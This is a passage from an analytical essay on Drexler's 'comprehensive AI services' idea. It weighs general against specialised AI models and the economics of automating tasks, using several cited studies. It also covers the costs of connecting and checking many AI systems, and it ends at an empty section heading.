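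Automated research might also leave some gaps. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that automating AI research and development is not enough to produce superintelligence. One difficulty is that training needs examples, or at least some way to score the results. Commenting on Shah's summary, the computer engineer Wei Dai asked how anyone would build a service to predict how disruptive a new technology will be, since past cases are few and the next technology may not resemble them. A general-purpose reasoner might manage it, but Dai pointed out that such a system could also replace many of the narrow services. Shah offered no specific design but expected AI to keep learning to do more complex tasks.

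### Does closeness predict competence?

In the example above, the service closest to the discharge letter is the X-ray reader, at 0.64, compared with 0.60 for the translator. Both the letter and the X-ray reader are strongly medical, but the X-ray reader cannot translate, so a system that simply adapted the nearest service would start with the wrong one.

Drexler's report suggests that developers could address this problem by recording how well each service performs on each task, then training the embeddings so that distance predicts performance. This would move the discharge letter closer to the translator. But the training needs results from earlier attempts, and there may be none in a gap, so the predictions would be good for common tasks and much less reliable for new ones.

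Drexler's evidence for the method comes from systems that retrieve images, answer questions and recommend news or products. These systems show that embeddings can be used to judge relevance on a huge scale, but judging competence is harder. A shopper can ignore a bad recommendation, but a hospital may not notice a bad translation. Drexler presents embeddings as a promising way to build the matching system, and expects the picture of tiles to remain useful even if another method works better.

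The system also has to detect gaps in its services. A low score with every service is one sign of a gap, but only if the embedding represents the request accurately. If the embedding had missed the clinical shorthand, the discharge letter might have scored 0.96 with the translator, which could have returned a fluent but wrong translation. Catching this error requires checking the result as well as the match.

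In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler (2025) expects AI systems to take over this work as well, identifying missing specialisations, creating training data, training models and connecting them to the rest. Drexler thinks the whole cycle could shrink from months to hours where the risks are low and good measures of performance exist. Those are demanding conditions, since many of the tasks that people still do are hard to automate partly because nobody has a quick and reliable way to tell whether the result is good.

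### Where generality comes back

A service that can produce any other service may be a general AI under another name, and Ngo (2019) comes close to saying so in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*. People use the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services also needed similar faculties, it would probably be more efficient to combine those services in one system, and more efficient still if that system could pick up new tasks as quickly as people do, without retraining. Ngo argues that such a system would be the kind of AGI that safety researchers usually worry about, rather than a service.

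Drexler thinks a high-level development service would mostly delegate, with narrower services choosing the design, the algorithm and the data. This is possible, but a person or system still has to work out what an unfamiliar request requires. Ngo expects that combining services for new tasks will take a broad understanding of the world.

How much making a service differs from learning a task also depends on how quickly the service can be made. A translator for discharge letters that takes a month to build is clearly a separate product, but if it takes a second, a user could hardly tell the portfolio from one system that learns as it goes. The remaining difference is that developers can test the new service before anyone uses it and can stop it from changing afterwards. That could matter a great deal for safety, but it does not make the portfolio less general.

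### Would one integrated system work better?

Shah agreed in 2019 that services would probably come before a general agent, but expected the agent to beat them at most tasks once someone could build it. Shah's reason was the record of end-to-end training, in which developers train one network to go from input to output instead of designing separate stages. This approach had already beaten staged designs in computer vision and language processing, and seemed to be beating them in robotics. Shah expected integrated systems to gradually replace those built from separate parts as computing power, data and model size grew.

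Ngo's example of work that is hard to split is writing a commentary on Drexler's ideas, which meant keeping an overall impression of them in mind, updating it while writing, and drawing on a wide range of background knowledge. It isn't obvious how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that writes the essay. Ngo objects to requiring that people understand what each module does and what passes between modules, rather than to modules as such, because learned structures tend to work better than human designs. Ngo sees a dilemma in which powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

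Drexler replied to Shah by email that people think of a single agent as simpler and more efficient because they picture it as a closed box, which hides the machinery the agent still needs.

The evidence from end-to-end training shows that splitting up one task by hand often works badly, which is a narrower claim than Shah's conclusion. It does not show that driving, translation and chemistry belong in the same system. A self-driving car trained end to end would be highly integrated but still able only to drive, and Drexler's report explicitly allows services of this kind. On this evidence alone, one would expect fairly broad services, but not necessarily a single service covering every task.

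A commenter on Shah's post described a middle option in which several services, including a translator and a keyboard's autocorrect, use one language service and send their errors back to improve it. Shah broadly agreed that such mixtures are possible, but warned that the shared representation would become harder for people to interpret as the services grew more entangled.

Hanson, an economist, thinks the dispute is about how "lumpy" tasks are. A lump is a set of tasks that would be done much less efficiently if split among separate services. Economists ask a similar question about why firms make some things and buy others. Firms tend to make what they must coordinate closely with their main decisions, or what would be hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller firms tend to be more efficient, which is why most scholars reject Marx's prediction that a few giants would take over unregulated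 economies. Hanson thinks Drexler's critics are repeating Marx's mistake, and adds that even the best machine-learning systems of the time had a lot of internal structure.

The comparison with firms usefully turns a vague argument about integration into a question about particular tasks. But we can't tell from evidence about firms how large the integrated units in AI will be. Firms are limited partly by the difficulty of managing thousands of people with their own interests and knowledge, and a single model might avoid much of that difficulty.

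### What language models changed

In his report, Drexler called generality "a challenge, not a default", which was a fair description in 2019. Face recognition and image classification used different networks, and neither kind could translate a sentence or play Go. Drexler expected diminishing returns from trying to make one system cover all human knowledge, and found it hard to imagine what that would mean.

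OpenAI released GPT-2 soon afterwards, and its successors could each translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Shah and Ngo had also expected services to come well before general systems. But in language-based work, general models arrived while many jobs still had no specialised service.

Barnett (2023), in *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, compares the cost of automating each task from scratch with the cost of adapting one general model to many tasks. If automating each task from scratch costs $1 trillion, a hundred tasks cost $100 trillion, and companies would automate them slowly, starting with the most profitable. If a general model instead costs $999 billion to build and $1 billion to adapt to each task, the first task still costs $1 trillion, but a hundred cost only about $1.1 trillion and a thousand about $2 trillion, so after a long wait many tasks would be automated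 at once.

The numbers are hypothetical, and Barnett accepts that Drexler may not have meant that every service would be trained from scratch. Drexler suggested fine-tuning existing services and reusing them elsewhere, but his proposal lacked a shared starting point broad enough to be adapted to almost any task with little extra training. The shift to broad automation might also be gradual. Barnett estimated that going from a model that can automate a few valuable tasks to one that can automate almost everything would take 5 to 10 orders of magnitude more computing power for training, or between 100,000 and 10 billion times as much.

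In Barnett's account, specialised models would still exist because large general models cost more to run. A company might adapt a general model for translation and then compress it, while a model that does a chief executive's job would probably need to stay broad. Most services would then be adapted from a few general models, which only a few firms could afford to build, rather than trained independently.

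Drexler revisited the report in 2023 and conceded that language models had substantially weakened the argument that a general agent would be more complex than a set of services, since they showed that one system could have a wide range of abilities. General agents also looked easier to build than Drexler had thought. But Drexler still saw no good reason to prefer them, and argued that general ability makes specialised services easier to produce, since developers can adapt one model to many roles.

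### Generality as one role among many

By 2025 Drexler had given general models a permanent place in the design. In *Orchestrating Intelligence*, Drexler admits to having had "no idea" in 2019 how strong and general language models could become. Drexler now expects large general models to interpret requests, keep track of the context and direct the work, while smaller models provide speed and detailed knowledge. The general model's job is then one specialised role among others. This is a move to arrangement (b), narrow models under a general orchestrator.

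The economic case is that training costs grow faster than model size. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (the adjustable values inside it) times the amount of training data. The best amount of data grows in proportion to the parameters, so the computation grows with roughly the square of the model's size. The computation used to train one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion each. The 10,000 small models would have 100 times as many parameters in total, and each would be far cheaper to run.

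The comparison overstates the gain in useful knowledge. Many of the small models would need to learn the same language and basic facts, so much of their capacity would hold duplicates. Under the same rule, each small model trains on a hundredth of the large model's data, so 10,000 of them would also need 100 times as much data in total. That much good specialised data may not exist for medicine or materials science, and models that share data would overlap even more. Drexler does say that the comparison counts only computation.

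Drexler also says that it takes expertise to decide where a specialised model would help, collect its data and judge its output. This expertise is mostly found in hospitals, universities and engineering departments. AI companies have less of it, so they found it easier to keep enlarging general models. Drexler expects these barriers to fall as AI assistants guide experts through building their own models. A cardiologist, for example, could start by adapting a general model and eventually develop one that combines medical images with simulations of the heart's electrical activity.

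Drexler describes Biomni, a biomedical system from Stanford, as an early example. In Biomni, a language model directs 150 specialised tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, which shows that a general model can coordinate many narrow resources. But many of those resources are ordinary software and data, so Biomni is only partial evidence for a portfolio of specialised AI models. The essay's evidence of a wider shift in industry is weaker, because it comes from a footnote in which Claude summarises another AI system's research and readers are asked not to cite the details as facts.

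A more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, puts less weight on whether the models themselves are narrow. In its proposal, competing AI systems suggest plans, people choose among them with advice from other systems, and specialised systems carry out tasks with fixed limits on their authority and resources. The tasks have to stay bounded, but one general model could fill many of the roles. This makes the proposal much easier to reconcile with language models, but gives up much of the 2019 prediction about how developers would achieve broad coverage. *How and why to read Drexler on AI* notes that Drexler has said little about when people might still want agents. That will affect coverage too, because a company that already has a capable general agent may see no reason to pay for a separate service.

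## When a specialised system is worth building

A portfolio grows one system at a time, and somebody has to pay for each addition. Its coverage therefore depends on which tasks are worth automating as well as on which tasks AI can do. In the simplest version, a specialised system is worth building if

N × S × T > C

where N is the number of firms that use the system, S is what it saves each of them in a year, T is the number of years it stays useful, and C is the total cost of its data, development, upkeep and running.

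Suppose a specialised system costs $300,000 to build and saves each firm that uses it $5,000 a year for three years. Each firm saves $15,000 in total, so 20 firms have to use the system for it to break even. If AI systems took over the development and cut the cost to $3,000, a single firm would recover it in about seven months. (These figures are invented and ignore interest.) The share of economic tasks that a portfolio of specialised systems could cover depends heavily on which of these two figures is closer to the real development cost.

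### The long tail of tasks

Rare, local and fast-changing tasks score low on this formula, each for a different reason. A museum that dates medieval floor tiles twice a year would save little by automating the job, so S is small. A town's rules on parking permits apply nowhere else, so N is 1. A system that fills in one funder's grant form stops working when the funder redesigns the form, so T is short. If the $300,000 system lasted one year instead of three, it would need 60 firms instead of 20.

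Such tasks form a long tail, and none involves enough work to pay for its own system. Leaving any one of them unautomated costs almost nothing, but failing to automate the whole group could hold back growth if these tasks are weak links.

*Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a small bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year. Checking that ingredients haven't spoiled makes up about 6% of their duties, so a camera system that did all the checking would save about $14,000 a year. The paper estimates that a computer vision system (AI that interprets images) would cost $1,765,000 to engineer and $242,840 a year to maintain. At those prices and the paper's 5% discount rate, about 44 such bakeries would have to share one system for five years to cover the engineering. Even a "bare-bones" version, with free data, free computing and a small team,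 would cost $122,840 a year to maintain, more than eight times what the bakery would save.

Driving is at the other extreme, because Waymo can spread even an enormous development cost over millions of rides. A storm forecast similarly serves everyone in the storm's path.

### Estimates for visual tasks

Svanberg and colleagues applied this reasoning to 414 visual tasks in American businesses. They asked people who knew each task how accurate a worker has to be, estimated the cost of an AI system that matched that accuracy, and compared that cost with the wages. If every firm built its own systems, 23% of the work, measured by pay, would be worth automating. With the bare-bones costs, the share rose only to 49%.

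They also found that each tenfold cut in cost makes roughly the same additional share of work worth automating. Some tasks weren't worth automating even for $1,000, while others could have justified spending more than $100 million. According to Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI*, a summary by some of the same researchers, even a firm with more than a million workers could not justify automating the last 15% of its visual tasks. But if providers sold systems to whole industries at competitive prices, automation would be worthwhile for as much as 88% of the work.

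That model allowed only two choices, automating a task completely or not at all. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, a follow-up by many of the same researchers, let firms choose how accurate a system to buy and keep workers for whatever it can't do. For a given amount of work, the firm's total cost is

[δ(1 − r(a)) + (1 − δ)] × W + κ(a)

Here W is what the task costs when people do all of it, and δ is the share of the task that is visual. An AI system with accuracy a takes over a share r(a) of the visual part and costs κ(a) to build and run. The firm picks the accuracy that minimises the total cost, or buys no system if that is cheaper.

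κ rises steeply as accuracy approaches perfection, because each further improvement takes more data and computing power than the one before. A firm may therefore do best to stop at a system that handles most of the work. To find out how steeply costs rise, Li and colleagues fine-tuned an image model in 80 set-ups with different amounts of data, model sizes and numbers of categories. On a task with two categories, a small set-up would replace 80% of the visual labour. A medium one, with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times as large, would replace 91%. With 500 categories, the same upgrade raises the share from 35% to 75%.

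The paper works out r(a) from information theory:

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

H_task is the uncertainty before anyone looks at the image, H_AI is what remains after the AI system answers, and H_req is what remains after a competent worker finishes. You can think of each as a number of yes/no questions. Suppose a worker sorts photographs into eight equally common types, which takes three questions, so H_task is 3. If H_AI is 1 and H_req is 0.2, the system takes over (3 − 1)/(3 − 0.2), or 71%, of the work. Automation is complete once the AI's answers leave no more uncertainty than the worker's.

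The estimated 71% time saving assumes that working time is proportional to the number of questions a person still has to settle. The evidence for this is mainly psychology experiments in which people took longer to choose when they were more uncertain. That seems weak evidence for savings at work, since someone who has to examine every photograph anyway may save much less time.

### Sharing systems between firms

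Li and colleagues applied the model to 420 visual tasks. They used survey answers from 3,778 people, American wage data, and GPT-4o's estimates of each task's complexity, which researchers checked. When each firm builds its own systems, 10.8% of the work is worth automating, 2.4% fully and 8.4% partially. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

The figure rises from 10.8% to 96.7% if all the firms in a narrowly defined industry share each system, and to 99.6% if the whole economy shares it. In this model, the number of users therefore matters far more than the difficulty of the tasks.

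Difficulty still affects how work is divided between AI and people. If firms across an industry shared systems, AI would take over about 24% of airport security screeners' working time, nearly all of it through full automation, because their visual tasks involve few categories. Zoologists spend about 13% of their time on two visual tasks with more than 250 categories each. AI would take over roughly half of that work without fully automating either task.

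Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their results support this mainly for firms that act alone. When the whole economy shares each system, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points, because the high cost of the last bit of accuracy is small for each user when enough users split it.

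The figures for sharing are best read as upper limits, because they hold only if everyone in an occupation does a given task similarly enough for one system to serve them all. They also leave out the cost of selling the system and fitting it to each firm. Svanberg and colleagues warned that visual work is so fragmented that providers would probably need a large sales and coordination effort. The 99.6% also covers only a small part of the task space, because the visual work worth automating makes up less than 4% of American pay. The list of tasks in the model is also fixed, but in practice developers would have to pay again for each new task.

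The figure for separate firms, by contrast, is probably too low now. It is less than half the 2024 estimate, probably in part because the newer model counts savings only on the visual part of each task and assumes firms retrain their systems six times a year instead of once. But both papers take their engineering costs from a single IBM forecasting project. Li and colleagues adjusted its costs for wage growth since 2018 and assumed that the system for every task costs $2.14 million to build and $295,000 a year to maintain. The project predates AI systems that can write software, so its costs are a poor guide to what engineering will cost when AI does most of it.

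### When AI does the development

Cheaper development alone would not bring the cost of the $300,000 system down to $3,000. Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, cites a common rule of thumb that operation, maintenance and later changes make up 60–80% of the lifetime cost of business software. If the same is true of this system, cutting its development cost by 99% would still leave a total of about $181,000 to $241,000, which 13 to 17 firms would have to share. For the system to be worth building for one firm, AI would have to do most of the upkeep too. That is plausible, since coding agents have begun to monitor software, find faults and write fixes, and the rule of thumb predates these agents by decades.

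Klotz argues that AI helps software vendors as much as it helps firms that might build their own software, and that vendors can spread the cost of upkeep and legal compliance over all their customers. On this view, firms should build simple utilities and the software that sets them apart from competitors, but keep buying most systems that are regulated or that they can't operate without. The argument is theoretical, but the division makes sense for a portfolio of specialised systems. Vendors would supply systems for common tasks, and firms could build some of the systems that are too local for any vendor to offer.

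An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University shows how cheap a specialised system can already be. In *Better Harnesses, Smaller Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adapted the software around small general models to seven kinds of work, including checking attendance records, approving budgets and testing websites, without changing the models themselves. A larger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read records of the small model's failures, rewrote the instructions, tools and automatic checks, tested the result and tried again. For budget approval, it gave the small model a fixed plan and fewer tools, and added a check that stopped the small model from sending the same message repeatedly.

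Each search for a better version had a budget of $20. The researchers ran three searches for each combination of task and model and kept the best result, so $60 is a fairer figure. That is still tens of thousands of times cheaper than the IBM project. But the comparison overstates the newer method's savings, because the small models could already read instructions and use tools, and the tasks came with ready-made software environments. Someone also had to supply 50 to 100 examples of each task, with results that a computer could check. For an unusual task, collecting those examples could easily cost more than the search.

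The method also did worse on varied work, with accuracy falling from 89.1% to 68.0% when the researchers mixed more kinds of workflow into two of the tasks. It could therefore bring many small, repetitive tasks into the portfolio, but it helps much less with jobs that are different each time.

### Specialised and general models on the same work

So far the alternative to a specialised system has been a person, but increasingly it is a general model that can already do the task. As in Barnett's example, the cost of training is then spread across many different tasks, and adding a rare one may take only new instructions.

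Several recent tests compare the two on office and software work, although they differ in what counts as specialised. Besides the seven tasks from Carnegie Mellon, they include the following:

- *Salesforce Koa* (2026) describes a model that the software company Salesforce trained to use business tools. The developers started from Nemotron, an openly available general model with 120 billion parameters, and trained it further on public and artificial data. One of the tests was CRMAgentBench, a set of tasks from customer-management software.
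- *EntWorld* (2026) tests agents on 1,756 tasks in business software, which they operate through the screen. Its authors trained an agent of their own by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts.
- Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, studied a home-automation system that people already use. They divided its work into five steps, from recognising what kind of request someone has made to writing code, and gave nine models 280 cases. The small models had no extra training for the job.

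| Test | Specialised or smaller system | Larger or general model |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, average of seven tasks | Gemma 4 26B with adapted software: 80.2% | Gemini 3.1 Pro with standard software: 89.7% |
| *Salesforce Koa*, customer-management tasks | Koa, tuned from Nemotron: 87% | GPT-4.1: 82%; untuned Nemotron: 79% |
| *EntWorld*, business software | Agent trained by reinforcement learning: 56.9% | GPT-4.1: 47.6% |
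| Kasnesis and colleagues, home automation | Best small model for each step, untuned: 91.8% | Claude Sonnet 5: 95.4% |

The clearest evidence that specialisation helps comes from comparing Koa with the model it came from. Further training added eight percentage points and brought Koa level with a 550-billion-parameter version of Nemotron, so specialising helped about as much here as making the model more than four times as large. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, cites a case with an even larger difference in size, in which a model with 8 billion parameters, trained to pick the right tool from a library of more than 10,000, did better than one with 402 billion on a benchmark of real software tools.

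The wins over GPT-4.1 are much less informative because OpenAI released that model in April 2025 and general models have improved greatly since. The cheaper systems come close to the newer models in the table but lose to them. A specialised system that beats today's general models may also need replacing when the next generation arrives, which would shorten its useful life, T.

The adapted small model did match or beat Gemini on some individual tasks. It scored 98.3% on budget approval, compared with Gemini's 97.3%, and 98.1% on website testing, compared with 85.7%. But it scored 65.0% on reorganising code, compared with Gemini's 86.1%, and 45.6% on running a shopping site, compared with 76.7%. The shopping comparison favours Gemini because the examples were filtered to keep only those that a leading general model could solve. But Gemini was not given software adapted to the task, which might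 have made it better or cheaper.

A test on supplier invoices at first seems to show that the most capable model can be the wrong choice. In the World Economic Forum's *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice* (2026), Rui Yang Teo describes a system that investigates invoice errors for a large company. Teo and a co-author at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran four combinations of models on the same 44 invoices. The premium combination resolved 91% without human help, a budget one 95%, and a mid-priced one 100%. Every failure came at the step of deciding whether two invoices were duplicates, where the premium model tended to hedge on borderline cases.

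The gap between 91% and 100% is four invoices, which could easily be chance. The test also compares price levels, and Teo does not say that anyone tuned a model for invoices, so it isn't evidence for specialised models as such. The results on cost are more useful. One combination kept the premium model for reasoning but used a cheaper one to read the documents. It needed about 68% more computation per invoice because the reasoning model first had to clean up the text. A cheaper specialist can therefore raise the total cost if its output creates extra work for the next system.

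A single task can also include many unusual cases. At the same company, one regional division processes 97% of its invoices without human intervention and another only 67%. Obstacles include inconsistent tax treatment and suppliers with bank accounts in several currencies. A specialised system that handles most invoices well may still leave the ones with such complications to people.

### The case for small models

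*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025), a position paper by Belcak and colleagues, argues that most of the work inside AI agents doesn't need a large model. An agent typically uses its model for a few repeated tasks, such as classifying a request or filling in the details of a software command in a strict format. The paper estimates that a model with 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less to run than one with 70 to 175 billion, and that tuning it takes only a few hours on a graphics processor.

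Its proposed method turns the general model's own work into training material:

1. Developers record what the agent asks its general model to do and what the model answers.
2. They remove private information, aiming for 10,000 to 100,000 examples.
3. Software groups similar requests, and each group becomes a candidate for a specialised model.
4. Developers choose a small model for each group and fine-tune it on the examples, sometimes by training it to imitate the large model.
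5. They repeat the process as use of the system changes.

According to *Exstill*, the same researchers estimated that small models could handle 40–70% of the calls to large models in three openly available agent systems. Identifying such calls is a way to find common tasks. Rare tasks seldom produce 10,000 examples, so the general model would still handle them.

In their position paper, Belcak and colleagues discuss two main objections to their own view. The first is that larger models understand language better than small ones of the same generation, even on narrow tasks. They reply that tuning can close the gap, and that agents break their work into pieces too simple for the difference to matter much. The second is that a provider can keep a general model busy with requests of every kind, while a specialist's server may sit idle. Suppose a small model costs a tenth as much per request when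 both models are fully busy. If the large model stays fully busy but the small model's server is in use only 5% of the time, each request to the small model costs twice as much as one to the large model. Belcak and colleagues accept that which model is cheaper depends on the case, although better ways of sharing hardware should help the small one.

The Carnegie Mellon results can be used to calculate when a cheaper specialist saves money. The best small model cost about $0.07 per job on average, compared with $1.74 for Gemini, the general model. A $60 search would therefore pay for itself after 37 jobs. If Gemini's price fell by 90% and the small model's stayed the same, recovering the $60 would take nearly 600 jobs, or about 24 years for a firm that does the task twice a month.

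For many tasks, mistakes matter more than running costs. Gemini costs about 24 times as much to run as the small model, but the small model's failure rate was about 9.5 percentage points higher. Gemini is therefore cheaper overall if each failure costs more than about $17.50 to fix, and half an hour of an office worker's time could easily cost that much. The specialist is cheaper overall where it is just as accurate as the general model, as in budget approval, or where mistakes are cheap to fix.

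In the home-automation study, the best all-round small model was statistically indistinguishable from Claude Sonnet 5 in four of the five steps, although the samples were small enough to hide a real difference. It was clearly worse only at writing code, where it scored 80% and Sonnet 5 scored 100%. Most of its errors involved unfamiliar rules in the home-automation software, while it did well on code that resembled ordinary Python.

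Some of the smaller models also couldn't tell when to do nothing. When Kasnesis and colleagues asked for devices in a different building, one model switched on or adjusted something else in 87% of cases. Another gave the same empty answer to every request, so it appeared to refuse all the impossible ones correctly. Restricting the models to the names of real devices would not have solved the problem, since 76% of the mistaken commands already named a real device in the building. This is a practical version of the problem with Drexler's tiles, where a service has to recognise that a request is outside its range.

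A mixture of models came close to the general model at much lower cost. The researchers tried 46 requests in a working installation, and a person judged whether the right thing had happened. Models hosted on a provider's servers succeeded on 40 of them when they did every step. Small local models that left only the planning and coding to a hosted model succeeded on 39, at 28% of the cost. Small models alone succeeded on 36 and cost nothing per request, not counting the computer they ran on. In one case the small models were also safer. Asked to turn on the lights when the living-room door opened, the large model switched on every light in the house, while the small models replied that the door had no sensor.

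*Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends a similar mixture, with small models as the default and large ones for the hardest cases. In the 280-case home-automation test, most of the savings came from controlling devices, where each request to the large model had to list every device in the building. That step accounted for 81% of the spending on the large model, and a small 12-billion-parameter model could already do it with 95.7% accuracy.

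## What it costs to connect the systems

Even a specialised system that is cheap to build and run has to exchange work with the other systems. The integration cost is the cost of building and maintaining those connections. The coordination cost is broader and also includes assigning work, communicating and checking during a job. Common technical standards can greatly reduce the integration cost. They reduce the cost of checking much less, and that is probably the larger cost wherever the systems' outputs have to agree with one another.

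### What a connection needs

In the finance example, one agent extracts figures from filings and another runs code on them. A dependable connection between the two needs several things:

- A data format. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Going Headless?*, give the example of one component that writes dates as MM-DD-YYYY when the next one requires YYYY-MM-DD.
- A shared meaning for each field. Both agents have to treat "revenue" as the same quantity, whether in thousands or millions, and before or after refunds.
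- Permissions. The analyst needs the filings but should not be able to open the payroll.
- Error handling. If the extractor stops halfway, the analyst has to wait, try again or give up. Trying again is harmless when reading a filing, but could pay a supplier twice.
- Upkeep, because either agent may change at any time.

A receiving system usually rejects data in the wrong format at once, but an error in meaning can go unnoticed. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) documents a case in software that lets AI systems use GitHub, a site where programmers store code. If an AI system asks this software to create a project and supplies only a name, version 1.3.0 makes the project public, while version 1.4.0 makes it private. Both versions accept the same request, so a system that expects the newer behaviour could publish confidential code if it reached an older copy. The paper also describes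 a database tool, DBHub, whose older version changed data even in read-only mode, while a newer one refused the same request. Comparing the tools' published descriptions can't reveal such changes if the descriptions stay the same.

The GitHub software follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A program that offers tools through this standard is called an MCP server. *Repairing Model Context Protocol Software* (2026) lists more mundane faults in these servers. A server's description of a tool may not match the code behind it, its error messages may end up in the channel meant for data, or it may rely on settings that are missing from the computer where it runs.

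Changes to MCP servers are also common. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, and that two in five of the changes were silent. Another 370 servers had moved to a different host but kept their name.

### Connecting in pairs or through a standard

Connecting each of n systems directly to every other takes n(n−1)/2 connections. Ten systems need 45, and 1,000 need 499,500. If all the systems follow a common protocol instead, each needs one connection to that protocol, so 1,000 systems need 1,000 connections. Adding another system then takes one new connection instead of 1,000.

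A real portfolio would need far fewer connections than one for every pair of systems, because most pairs have no reason to exchange work. A translation system, for example, rarely needs a plant identifier. If each of the 1,000 systems exchanged work with five others, there would be 2,500 pairwise connections, and a common protocol would cut the number by a factor of 2.5, rather than the factor of 500 that applies when every pair is connected.

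A protocol can set the format and give every system the same way to request permission or report an error, but it can't ensure that two systems use the same definition of a term like "revenue". Each of the 2,500 pairs that exchange work may still need its own agreed definitions, unless everyone in a field adopts the same ones.

### Why people don't specialise without limit

Economists have long studied a similar problem among people. In *The Nature of the Firm*, Coase (1937) asked why firms exist if markets can coordinate production. He answered that using a market has costs, such as finding out prices and negotiating a contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of those contracts with one, under which an employee agrees to follow directions within certain limits. But a firm gets harder to manage as it takes on more activities, so it tends to expand until organising one more transaction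 internally costs as much as buying from the market or leaving the work to another firm.

Becker and Murphy (1994), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, a paper that first appeared in 1992, apply the same logic to specialisation. In their model, the net output of each member of a team of n people is

y = B(H, n) − C(n)

B is the benefit of working in a team. It grows with H, the general knowledge available, and with n, because each person in a larger team can concentrate on a smaller share of the tasks. C is each member's share of the coordination cost, which also grows with n. Specialisation should stop where one more specialist would add as much to the cost as to the benefit.

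Suppose that B is the square root of n and C is 0.1n. Net output per member is then highest in a team of 25, at 2.5. If the coordination cost falls by half, to 0.05n, the best team size rises to 100 and net output per member rises to 5. These numbers are invented, but the benefit has the same form as in Becker and Murphy's example. Lowering the cost of connecting systems could therefore make it worthwhile to divide work much more finely.

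In practice, people limit how narrowly they specialise. Most paediatricians do not specialise in a single childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong with their child and would have to visit several doctors. Specialists are more common for cancer and liver disease, which take a lot of knowledge to detect and treat. A historian who covered only a few years of history would also constantly need help from colleagues who covered the years before and after.

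Both B and C may be smaller for AI than for people. Part of C comes from conflicts of interest, since people in large teams have more reason to shirk or to hold out for a larger share. Systems with a single owner could avoid much of that, though they could still miscommunicate. B may be smaller because a general model is much less limited by the lack of time that pushes people to specialise. If specialising brings little benefit, a few broad systems will do better than many narrow ones, even when the narrow ones are easy to connect.

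### A model of coordination among AI systems

Klein and Wieczorek (2026), in *The Headless Firm*, argue that AI agents change how coordination costs grow. They are the founders of Mantix, a company that builds infrastructure for businesses using such agents, so they have a commercial interest in the answer. Their model divides the coordination cost over a period into three parts:

C = integration + verification + governance

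Integration costs the same amount, a, for each connection maintained. The number of connections among n systems grows roughly with n² if every system connects directly to every other, and with n if they share a protocol. Klein and Wieczorek assume that governance, meaning audits and policy checks, costs the same per job in both cases, so it doesn't affect the comparison.

That leaves verification, or checking that the results are right. For each job it costs

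b·k^γ + d·q·k²

Here k is the number of systems the job uses. The term b·k^γ is the cost of checking each system's work separately, and γ reflects how far developers can reuse their tests. With γ = 1, checking ten systems costs ten times as much as checking one, while with γ = 0.5 it costs about 3.2 times as much. The term d·q·k² is the cost of cross-checks between systems, where q is the fraction of the job's systems that are coupled, meaning that their outputs must be consistent with each other. The constants b and d set the cost of each kind of check.

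For a job with k = 10, γ = 0.5, q = 0.2 and b = d = 1, the separate checks cost about 3.2 and the cross-checks cost 20. Coupling therefore accounts for 86% of the total, even though only two of the ten systems are coupled.

Klein and Wieczorek conclude that portfolios should work well where systems mostly read data or take actions that people can easily reverse, as in research and analytics. They expect little benefit in bank ledgers or safety-critical control, where many records or components have to agree at every moment. Their conclusion seems sensible and does not depend on the exact formula.

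### Problems with the formula

The formula overstates the work of cross-checking. The job in the example couples two systems, which make one pair, so it needs one comparison, but the formula gives 20. Klein and Wieczorek reason that comparing every pair of m coupled systems takes work in proportion to m². Since m = qk, this would be q²k², or 4 in the example, but they write qk². The exact number of pairs is m(m−1)/2.

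| Coupled systems out of ten | Cross-checks in the formula (q·k²) | Actual number of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 45 |

Klein and Wieczorek correctly call the quadratic form a worst-case bound, but a bound 20 times too high is a poor guide to whether a job is worth splitting. The formula makes more sense under another definition of q they give, the probability that a job needs any cross-checks. If a fifth of jobs require comparing all ten systems, the average job needs 0.2 × 45 = 9 comparisons, and the formula is only about twice too high.

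The correction means that a job can be divided more finely. With the same values for the other parameters, cross-checks cost more than separate checks once a job uses three systems under the original formula, but only somewhere between 15 and 20 systems with an exact count of pairs. Beyond that point the number of pairs still grows roughly with k², so jobs that use very many systems remain expensive unless their parts are mostly independent.

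In the paper's instability result, portfolios lose their advantage if q grows in proportion to n, the number of systems that exist. But q is a fraction, so it can't exceed 1. Even if every system in a job were coupled to all the others, the cost under the original formula would be b·k^γ + d·k², or about 103 for ten systems, regardless of how many more existed. The cost per job could keep rising with the size of the portfolio only if jobs also used more systems. That might happen, since an orchestrator with more specialists to choose from may split the work more finely. But a portfolio of a million systems could still need little checking per job if each job used three of them.

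The model predicts that connecting another system through a mature protocol will take about the same effort however many systems there already are, and that coordination cost per job will stay roughly stable as the portfolio grows. Neither prediction has been tested. Klein and Wieczorek suggest testing them with engineers' work logs, but so far they offer only anecdotes, such as how quickly developers can connect a new tool through MCP.

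They also point out that before any of this, someone has to turn what people know about running the business into an explicit workflow that software can divide among systems. Much of that knowledge exists only in people's memories and habits, including the exceptions they make and the workarounds they use.

### How earlier standards worked out

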